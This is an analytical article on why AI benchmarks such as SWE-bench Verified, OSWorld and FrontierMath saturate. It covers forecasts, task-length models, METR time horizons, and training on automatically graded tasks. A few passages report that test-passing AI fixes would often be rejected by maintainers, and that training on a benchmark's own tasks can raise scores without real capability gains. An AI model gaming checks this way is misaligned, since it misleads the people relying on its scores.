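An S-shaped curve is clearly better than a straight line only for GPQA Diamond. For MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the two differ by only one or two points in AIC, which is too little to choose between them. The best S-shaped curve for HumanEval also levels off at 104%, which is impossible. For MATH, the straight line has a much better AIC, though partly because it has fewer parameters.

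If scores on MATH rose in a straight line, its log-odds rate of 0.11 is an average of very different values. The table implies a gain of 1.9 percentage points a month, which equals a rate of 0.21 when the score is 10% and 0.08 when it is 50%. The rates are therefore good enough to show that FrontierMath rose faster than GPQA Diamond, but a difference as small as 0.16 against 0.17 is not meaningful.

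Krakauer did not fit curves to any agentic test, and only 21% of the models in the data had a score on SWE-bench Verified. A curve fitted to those scores would have missed what happened next, because the data end in December 2025, in the middle of the plateau near 80%.

### What forecasters expected

If agentic tests were harder to saturate than they looked, forecasters should have tended to expect too much progress on them. AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, has run a forecasting survey each year since the end of 2024. The first, the survey of 421 forecasters mentioned earlier, included four benchmarks scored in percentages. The table's last column divides the actual rise in log-odds by the rise that the median forecaster expected.

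| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score | Actual rise as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 69% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 137% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 193% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 101% |

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on the other two agentic tests. Scores on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, rose almost twice as much as forecasters expected. Epoch AI thinks some of them doubted that companies would publish high scores on a test of hacking ability. For SWE-bench Verified, several forecasters argued that scores were starting to rise faster and that developers were working hard to raise them. Epoch AI considers those arguments broadly right and finds it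 puzzling that scores still fell short of the forecasts.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best reported scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat too high afterwards, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

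Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The forecasters were about as uncertain as they should have been, except on Cybench, where their ranges were too narrow. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better or worse than the rest.

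In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged the 2025 forecasts "about right" on benchmarks and opened a new survey, which included a question on FrontierMath Tier 4. The best score was then under 20%. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market, copied the question. In spring 2026, traders there already knew that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38%. They expected a best score of a little under 70% by the end of the year and gave a 4% chance to 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

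The market's rules allow a revised version of the test if its difficulty is comparable, so Epoch AI's corrections explain some of that miss. Even so, people who followed the scores closely and had just seen a new record thought the hardest tier would probably last into 2027.

### Longer lives or lower starts

The best argument that the newer tests lasted longer takes into account how fast models were improving. While scores on OSWorld climbed to 90%, the best models gained about 34 index points, compared with 26 during MMLU's climb and 11 during GSM8K's. Had progress stayed at 8 points a year, OSWorld would have taken about 51 months to reach 90% and SWE-bench Verified about 38, compared with 39 for MMLU. On this reading, the designers built tougher tests, but faster progress shortened their lifetimes. On Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed* (2026), Anson Ho says that most benchmarks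 now saturate within months, and that very good ones may last a year or two.

Agentic benchmarks may have lasted longer because they started with lower scores, since their advantage disappears against static sets that were also hard at first. The best models improved about as much while scores climbed on MATH and GPQA Diamond as they did while scores climbed on OSWorld. Humanity's Last Exam is an even closer match. It started at 8% and reached 74% after 22 months, while OSWorld started at 12% and the best general model reached 73% after the same number of months. Scores rose at nearly the same rate even though Humanity's Last Exam is a list of questions and OSWorld has a model operate a desktop computer. Tools helped on Humanity's Last Exam, and more of its 22 months fell in 2026, when models were stronger.

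The second reading fits SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld better, since neither covers a noticeably wider range of capability than GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam. It also fits FrontierMath, where scores started lowest and then rose fastest. At the rate of FrontierMath's first 16 months, going from 2% to 10% would take about seven months, so the low start accounted for nearly half of the time before models reached 50%. That delay was useful because FrontierMath could still measure progress after GSM8K and MATH no longer could, but it was little guide to how quickly scores would rise afterwards.

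## How task length keeps scores low and then lets them rise fast

A long task gives a model many chances to fail, which may explain why scores on some tests stay near zero and then climb quickly. In the simplest version, a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

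s = pⁿ

The table applies this to tasks of 30 and 318 steps. Agents take about 30 steps on an OSWorld task, and Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | under 0.001% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a single step, but over 318 steps it raises the score from 4% to 73%.

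When failures are rare, the score s on tasks of n steps is close to e^(−nf), where f = 1 − p is the failure rate per step. Halving f therefore changes the score to its square root. Repeated halvings raise a score of 0.01% to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. On a test with 100 tasks, the first halving adds about one solved task and the third adds 22, although both reduce the failure rate by the same factor.

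The number of steps affects when this climb happens, but not how long it takes. Going from 10% to 90% requires the per-step failure rate to fall about 22-fold, whether the task has 30 steps or 318. The longer task needs a per-step failure rate about 10.6 times lower to reach the same score. If that rate halved every four months, scores on the 318-step test would follow the same curve as scores on the 30-step test, about 14 months later.

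### Checking the model on OSWorld

XLANG Lab reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. A score of 83% over 30 steps implies a success rate of 99.38% per step, which would give 14% over 318 steps. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps and scored 13.9%. The best score when that benchmark launched was 20.6%.

The near-perfect match for Opus 4.7 is partly luck, because the success rate per step came from a different model. When Opus 4.8 made one tool call at a time, it averaged only 191 steps. The formula predicts 31% for that length, but the model scored 18.5%. Its best result, 20.6%, came from runs that grouped several calls into each step, averaging 103 steps and 482 calls. For those runs, the formula predicts 53% if we count steps and 5% if we count calls. The formula correctly predicts a steep drop, but the exact figure depends on what counts as a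 step.

Task length predicts scores less well when measured in human working time. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes people about 48 times as long as the median task on the original test, and an 83% success rate compounded over 48 times the length gives 0.83⁴⁸, or about 0.01%. Models scored far higher than that, so they must fail much less often per minute of human work on the longer tasks.

### Recovery and uneven steps

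An agent can notice and fix its mistakes, but the formula counts every mistake as fatal. If the agent fixes a share c of its mistakes, its effective failure rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and fixes 90% of its mistakes therefore does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none. Better checking could raise an agent's score on 318-step tasks from 4% to 73% without improving its accuracy on individual steps.

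Current agents seem to do little recovery and repair. On OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab found that every model it analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on them. The agents also dropped instructions, missed new information and skipped final checks, so the low share probably doesn't mean that there was little to repair.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If 317 steps are trivial and the model gets the last one right 20% of the time, it scores 20%, and adding more trivial steps doesn't change the score. The score then rises in proportion to the model's success rate on that step, without the sudden acceleration shown in the table.

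Differences between tasks flatten the curve too. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does one with an even chance of solving each task. Small gains in reliability would help the second model much more.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, because the number of steps depends on the agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

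To time a task, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks have an expert's figure instead, because METR could not get valid timings. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. P is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

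The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so doubling a task's length divides a model's odds of success by about 1.8. When a model's horizon doubles, its log-odds of success on any task rise by about 0.6. If horizons double every D months, log-odds rise by β/D a month, or 0.15 for a doubling time of four months. That is close to the observed rates of 0.17 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.16 on OSWorld, but FrontierMath's rates were higher, at 0.24 and 0.27.

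### Ord's half-life and the objections to it

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Success then halves at regular intervals, as in radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, so there is no need to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole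 task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

If the failure rate is constant, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Other results fit less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, describes 80% horizons as about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

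In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve. The curve gives the chance of completing a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, a model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 9% of eight-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would complete 25% and 0.4%.

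A falling failure rate may mean that agents become more reliable as they work through a task, or it may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict. Ord mentioned this second explanation in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

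If a task carries a total risk of failure H, one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−H), and two independent attempts both succeed with probability e^(−2H). With a constant failure rate, two successes on a one-hour task are therefore as likely as one success on a two-hour task with the same failure rate. By the same reasoning, the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should be shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of 4. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the factor was only 2.3 to 2.4.

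Attempts at the same task therefore agree more often than the half-life model allows. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates suggest that the failure rate rises during a task. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be only a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao concludes that separating these explanations would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

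METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have the same result only 3% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore depended on which task it was given rather than on random slips along the way. This weakens pⁿ as an explanation for whole-benchmark scores, since small gains in reliability matter most for tasks that a model sometimes solves.

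### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks. Horizons for coding, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, compared with about every four months on METR's own tasks. Doubling took about three months on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, but about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

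Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so length in minutes can't explain why models did so badly on it. The early agents' misplaced clicks are a likelier cause, since even a short task needs several accurate clicks. METR suspected that poor tools kept the horizons short, but noted that this might not explain similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.

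The OSWorld figure is also very uncertain. METR had only overall scores, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, estimated task lengths from human demonstrations, and looked for the horizon that would produce each score.

On some tests, length barely matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. People can skip to the relevant part of a video, and a longer video doesn't necessarily require more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, longer questions were harder for GPT-4 Turbo but not much harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR found that the time humans needed stopped predicting success on the test as scores approached the top.

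### Horizons in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. In the new estimates, horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320.

METR soon had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By the time an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, METR's task suite was close to saturation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five tasks were that long.

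The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic timing error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected a mistake in its fitting method.

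METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful, so a horizon measured on coding tasks may not apply to work that requires judgment.

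### A rough formula for a benchmark's lifetime

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, they give a rough estimate of how long a test will last. Let T_now be the best model's horizon when the test comes out, T_long the human time for its longest tasks, and D the doubling time. After L months the horizon is T_now × 2^(L/D). Setting this equal to T_long gives

L = D log₂(T_long/T_now)

With a doubling time of four months, going from 10 minutes to four hours takes about 18 months. At that point the best model should solve half of the longest tasks and a larger share of the shorter ones. The formula assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get barely more difficult for models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though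 both are tenfold increases.

SWE-bench Verified seems to fit the formula well. GPT-4o's horizon was about five minutes on METR's newer suite, and nearly all the benchmark's tasks take under four hours. With D at four months, the formula gives an L of 22 months, and the best score passed 90% after 20 months.

This agreement depends heavily on the choice of D. The seven-month doubling time that METR published in 2025 gives 39 months. The 89-day figure gives 16 months, and METR's horizon passed four hours at about that time, with Claude Opus 4.5. But the record on SWE-bench Verified didn't reach 90% until almost five months later.

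METR's curve also allows a more detailed test. The next table shows whole-benchmark scores predicted from each model's horizon. The predictions use a slope of 0.6 and typical lengths of 7 minutes for tasks under 15 minutes, 30 minutes for tasks between 15 minutes and an hour, and 120 minutes for tasks over an hour.

| Model | METR's horizon | Predicted SWE-bench Verified score | Developer's score |
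|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 87% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 90% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 95% | 81% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 96% | 94% |

The predictions are too low for GPT-4o and much too high during the plateau near 80%. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon doesn't explain its result, since the predicted score is 90% even at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval.

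Differences in how the tasks were timed may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's reviewers estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code, whereas METR timed people who were new to the task. An hour on SWE-bench may therefore represent more work than an hour on METR's suite. Multiplying the SWE-bench time estimates by four would lower GPT-5's predicted score to 69%, the same as its score in Vals AI's run. But it would also lower GPT-4o's predicted score to 10%, a third of its actual score, so no single correction fits both models. Something besides task length probably held scores down during the plateau.

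The formula suits FrontierMath less well because it is unclear what T_long should be. The mathematicians who wrote the Tier 4 problems spent weeks on them, but that time includes inventing the problems as well as solving them. When the tier came out, the best horizon on METR's tasks was about two hours. With a four-month doubling time, L is eight months if the problems take an expert eight hours and 25 months if they take 160 hours. The best score passed 50% between months 9 and 14, which fits a wide range of guesses for T_long.

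Even if the timings are accurate, expert hours might mean something different in mathematics. A specialist may need days to learn a technique from another field or find the right theorem, while a model that already knows it needs only a few steps. In such cases, the hours reflect what the specialist didn't know, and a model can skip most of them. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, apparently found a preprint for one Tier 4 problem.

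The score gap between the tiers also suggests that the time people need is a poor guide to how well models do here. With METR's slope of 0.6, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 would mean that Tier 4 problems take people only about 1.8 times as long. This is hard to believe because the lower tiers include undergraduate-level problems. However, errors in the problems may have distorted both scores.

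## How automatic checking and larger run-time budgets speed up progress

Models probably became more reliable so quickly partly because a program can grade all three tests, so developers can use the same kind of grading to train models. Task length doesn't explain this speed, though it may explain why scores start low and then climb.

### How a model learns from a grader

SWE-bench's tests, OSWorld's scripts and FrontierMath's answer checks all score attempts without a person's judgment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, needs this kind of automatic scoring. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the output of OSWorld's checking script as a "scalar reward", the usual term for the number that this kind of training is designed to increase.

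For software, each round of training starts with a batch of issues. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes batches of 16 issues with 64 attempts at each. The model works on an issue inside a scaffold, and a program then runs tests on the result. In the simplest case, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in successful attempts more likely.

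Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 16 of 64 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 64 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

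Training of this kind therefore works only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that figure falls to 6%. A model learns little from tasks far beyond its ability and much more once it starts to solve a few, which may be another reason why scores rise slowly at first and then quickly.

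A simpler method is to train a model to imitate only the attempts that passed. This also depends on automatic grading, but the attempts can come from a stronger model.

Both methods inherit the weaknesses of the tests. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Training on tests can therefore raise a benchmark score without making the fixes correspondingly more useful to maintainers.

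### Training on tasks like SWE-bench's

At first, researchers had few suitable tasks. SWE-bench came with about 19,000 training examples, but these included only the human fixes, not the software needed to run the tests.

For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 tasks with working tests from 11 Python projects, which took about 200 hours of human labour. They then trained an open model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Copying these stronger models raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Adding the trained model's own successes to the training data lowered its score on SWE-bench Lite from 15.3% to 8.7%.

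*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) started from working projects, used programs and language models to introduce bugs, and kept the bugs that broke existing tests. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human labour. Each task took less than two seconds of human work, compared with five minutes for SWE-Gym.

By February 2026, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 807,693 tasks, about 331 times as many as SWE-Gym had 14 months earlier. An AI agent prepared each project and wrote a script that had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. A second check rejected scripts that searched for the text of the fix instead of running the code. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, an Alibaba model whose training included these tasks, scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

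The effect of training is easiest to see within one family of models, so the next table shows scores for 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The last result comes from *daVinci-Env* (2026), which introduced the OpenSWE training set.

| Date | Training set | Tasks in the set | SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | – | 7.0% |
| December 2024 | SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 20.6% |
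| April 2025 | SWE-smith | 50,137 | 40.2% |
| March 2026 | OpenSWE | 45,320 | 62.4% |

The total rise is 3.1 log-odds, as much as the SWE-bench Verified record rose in about 18 months. But the original model could do more than its starting score shows. It got stuck repeating the same action on 29% of the tasks. It scored only 3.0% on SWE-bench Lite in the scaffold that Pan and colleagues mainly used, but 19.0% in one that split the work into fixed stages. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to work in an unfamiliar scaffold.

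Wei and colleagues separated some of these effects with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Their reward measured how closely a patch's text resembled the human fix, so they didn't need to run tests. When they gave each version of the model the right files and one attempt, the original scored 5.4%, largely because only 12% of its edits had the correct format. Imitation training raised the score to 29.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 34.8%, only about five points more than imitation.

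The quality of the tasks matters as well as their number. OpenSWE has slightly fewer tasks than SWE-smith, but its builders removed tasks that were unsolvable or too easy. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained the same model on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, and found that SWE-smith gave slightly worse results despite being much larger. Training on the paper's own set of real tasks raised a Qwen3 model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

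In the OpenSWE experiments, each doubling of the training data added about the same number of points to the score, so steady progress requires exponentially larger training sets. Published sets did grow roughly exponentially, doubling about eight times between SWE-Gym and SWE-Universe. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much those companies' models gained from larger training sets. Chen and colleagues note that some developers had used between 10,000 and 100,000 such tasks without publishing the technical details.

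### Training on computer-use tasks

Computer-use tasks are harder to produce in bulk than software tasks, because software projects usually come with tests but a spreadsheet task needs its own checking script. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) calls the lack of a reliable reward a central bottleneck and uses a model to judge each attempt. *OpenComputer* (2026) instead generates tasks with programmed checks for 33 desktop applications.

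The published gains from reinforcement learning are modest. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks raised OSWorld-Verified scores by 2.9, 2.0 and 2.8 points for three sizes of model, or seven to ten more tasks out of 361. All three models had already learned from examples of long tasks, so, as with Llama, these figures exclude the gains from imitation.

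Very small training sets may teach a model little beyond the tasks they contain. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained a model on 32 OSWorld tasks. The model's reward on those tasks rose steadily, but its score on the validation tasks hardly changed.

### Similar tasks and the test's own tasks

Pan, Yang, Wei and their colleagues all excluded SWE-bench's 12 projects from their main training sets, and Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that overlapped with known benchmarks. Their models' gains on SWE-bench therefore reflect skills that carried over to other projects.

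Training on a project that the benchmark uses can raise scores further, even if the training tasks differ from the test tasks. Yang and colleagues gave their trained model another 700 examples from SymPy, one of these projects, using code from before the test issues appeared. Its score on 22 SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, while its performance on other projects fell slightly. The gain is only about two tasks, but it suggests that a developer could raise a model's score by training it mainly on the benchmark's 12 projects, without making it better at programming in general.

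Some researchers have trained directly on OSWorld. *ComputerSD* (2026) uses 222 of its tasks for training and reserves the other 139 to test how well the skills carry over. But *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on OSWorld-Verified and reports its main results on the same benchmark, so the model has had graded practice on the test's own tasks. This isn't the same as memorising published answers, but the score is still weak evidence of how the model would do on new tasks.

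### Scaffolds and Epoch AI's re-run

Developers can also raise a score by changing the scaffold instead of the model. Brand and Denain cite SWE-bench Verified scores that rose from 23% to 33.2% for GPT-4o and from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a different scaffold. The 2025 model DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's scaffold, whereas its developer reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold. Some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, which ended the attempt.

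On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced that scaffold and retested the main models. The new version has editing tools in the formats that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Each attempt can process two million tokens, plus 20 million stored from earlier steps. Models rarely reach either limit unless they get stuck in a loop.

Scores rose after Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, but its changelog has no before-and-after figures for individual models. The closest available comparison is with OpenAI's results. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% and GPT-5.2 scored 74% after the upgrade, while OpenAI reported 76.3% and 80.0%. The blog attributes the difference to scaffolds, though the two organisations may also have used different tasks or settings. Epoch AI changed the tools, environments and token limits together, so it's unclear from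 the scores which change helped most.

The scaffold matters more for some models than for others. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists results for three scaffolds in February 2026, with scores ranging from 77.8% to 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 68.4% to 76.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with Vals AI's minimal scaffold, so the strongest models no longer needed a specialised one for this test. Scaffolds can still matter on harder tests. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 models scored higher with OpenAI's Codex than with a scaffold that offered only a command line.

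### More steps, attempts and tokens

The official OSWorld-Verified results, as copied by Yutori, include several systems tested with different limits on the number of steps:

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
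| CoACT-1 (composite agent) | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

Every system did much better with 50 steps than with 15. Beyond 50, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost five points.

The score rises by 1.52 log-odds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 15 steps to Sonnet 4.5 with 100. The newer model accounts for 0.70 of this rise (46%) if both models have 15 steps, and 1.12 (74%) if both have 100. No single percentage is correct, because the newer model also makes better use of the extra steps.

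Another option is to run a task several times and submit the best attempt. The system can't use the hidden tests to choose, so it needs another selector, such as a second model that judges the attempts. On OSWorld-Verified, Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt and 69.9% when it chose among ten.

Automatic checking also helped Pan and colleagues, who trained their selector on attempts that SWE-Gym's tests had already graded. With 16 attempts per task, the selector raised their model's score from 20.6% to 32.0%, about half the gain possible with a perfect selector, which would have reached 42.8%. Returns from adding more candidates diminish quickly. Wei and colleagues' model scored 33.6% with 20 candidate patches per issue, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500.

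Larger budgets had less effect on FrontierMath, where GPT-5 gained only four points from a token limit ten times higher. In Epoch AI's standard setup, a model can run Python but can't search the web, and it must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. By October 2025, ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, about 5% of the set, though searching may have contributed little to some of those solutions.

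### How much came from the models

The next table converts these effects into months of progress at the leading models' usual rates, which are 0.17 log-odds a month on both SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified, and 0.24 on FrontierMath.

| Change, with the same model | Score before and after | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: GPT-4o in a better scaffold | 23% to 33.2% | 3.0 months |
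| SWE-bench Verified: SWE-Gym model, best of 16 attempts | 20.6% to 32.0% | 3.5 months |
| OSWorld-Verified: Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 15 to 100 steps | 42.9% to 62.9% | 4.8 months |
| OSWorld-Verified: Agent S3, best of ten attempts | 62.6% to 69.9% | 1.9 months |
| FrontierMath: GPT-5 with ten times the tokens | 25% to 29% | 0.8 months |

Each of these changes can let developers reach a given score weeks or months sooner, but a developer can make most of them only once. They cannot keep scores rising for years unless developers continue to find new ones.

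Scaffolds mattered most at the beginning. Switching to the CodeR scaffold raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite by 2.65 log-odds, while the record on the full benchmark rose by 2.53 log-odds in its first ten months. Scaffolds could therefore account for nearly all of that rise, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the version of GPT-4 may have changed.

Later gains on SWE-bench Verified came almost entirely from the models rather than the scaffolds. In Vals AI's minimal scaffold, scores rose by 2.68 log-odds from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5, more than the 2.08 in the developers' own figures. Newer models may still take more steps or reason for longer in the same scaffold, but that extra effort is part of how the models work.

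Higher step limits also explain little of the rise in leading OSWorld-Verified scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 both had 100 steps when they scored 62.9% and 86.0%. Scaffold repairs may have contributed more. Anthropic's revised scaffold raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 0.41 log-odds, about a fifth of the best general model's total rise from 43.9% to 86.0%. On FrontierMath, the measured effect of the larger token limit is about 5% of the rise from 2% to 50%. This excludes any extra computing time used to get OpenAI's higher score for o3, which Epoch AI could not check.

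### General progress or targeted training

Even if most of the rise came from the models, they may have become more capable in general, and training on benchmark-like tasks may have contributed little. GPQA Diamond scores support this, because they rose about as fast as scores on the agentic tests over the same months. However, a program can grade GPQA Diamond too, so its scores don't show how fast models improved on tasks that lack automatic checks.

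Training in one subject can also improve a model in another. *daVinci-Env* reports that training on software tasks raised mathematics scores by up to 12 points. Reinforcement learning on software issues alone raised the MATH score of Wei and colleagues' Llama model from 63.2% to 73.7%, but mostly by improving how it formatted answers. When the marking also accepted another common answer format, the original model scored 70.9%, which leaves an improvement of less than three points. Other studies cited in *One to More, More to One* (2026) also found that gains in one domain don't carry over evenly to others.

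General progress is a weaker explanation for why developers' models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index and in mathematics, but trails it in software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, most generations of Claude have done better in software engineering than their overall index would predict, and Claude models have tended to do worse in mathematics. This lasting pattern suggests that developers' training choices matter.

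However, Astra's deficit in software engineering may depend on the choice of tests. OpenAI describes Astra as the best model for software engineering, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of command-line work.

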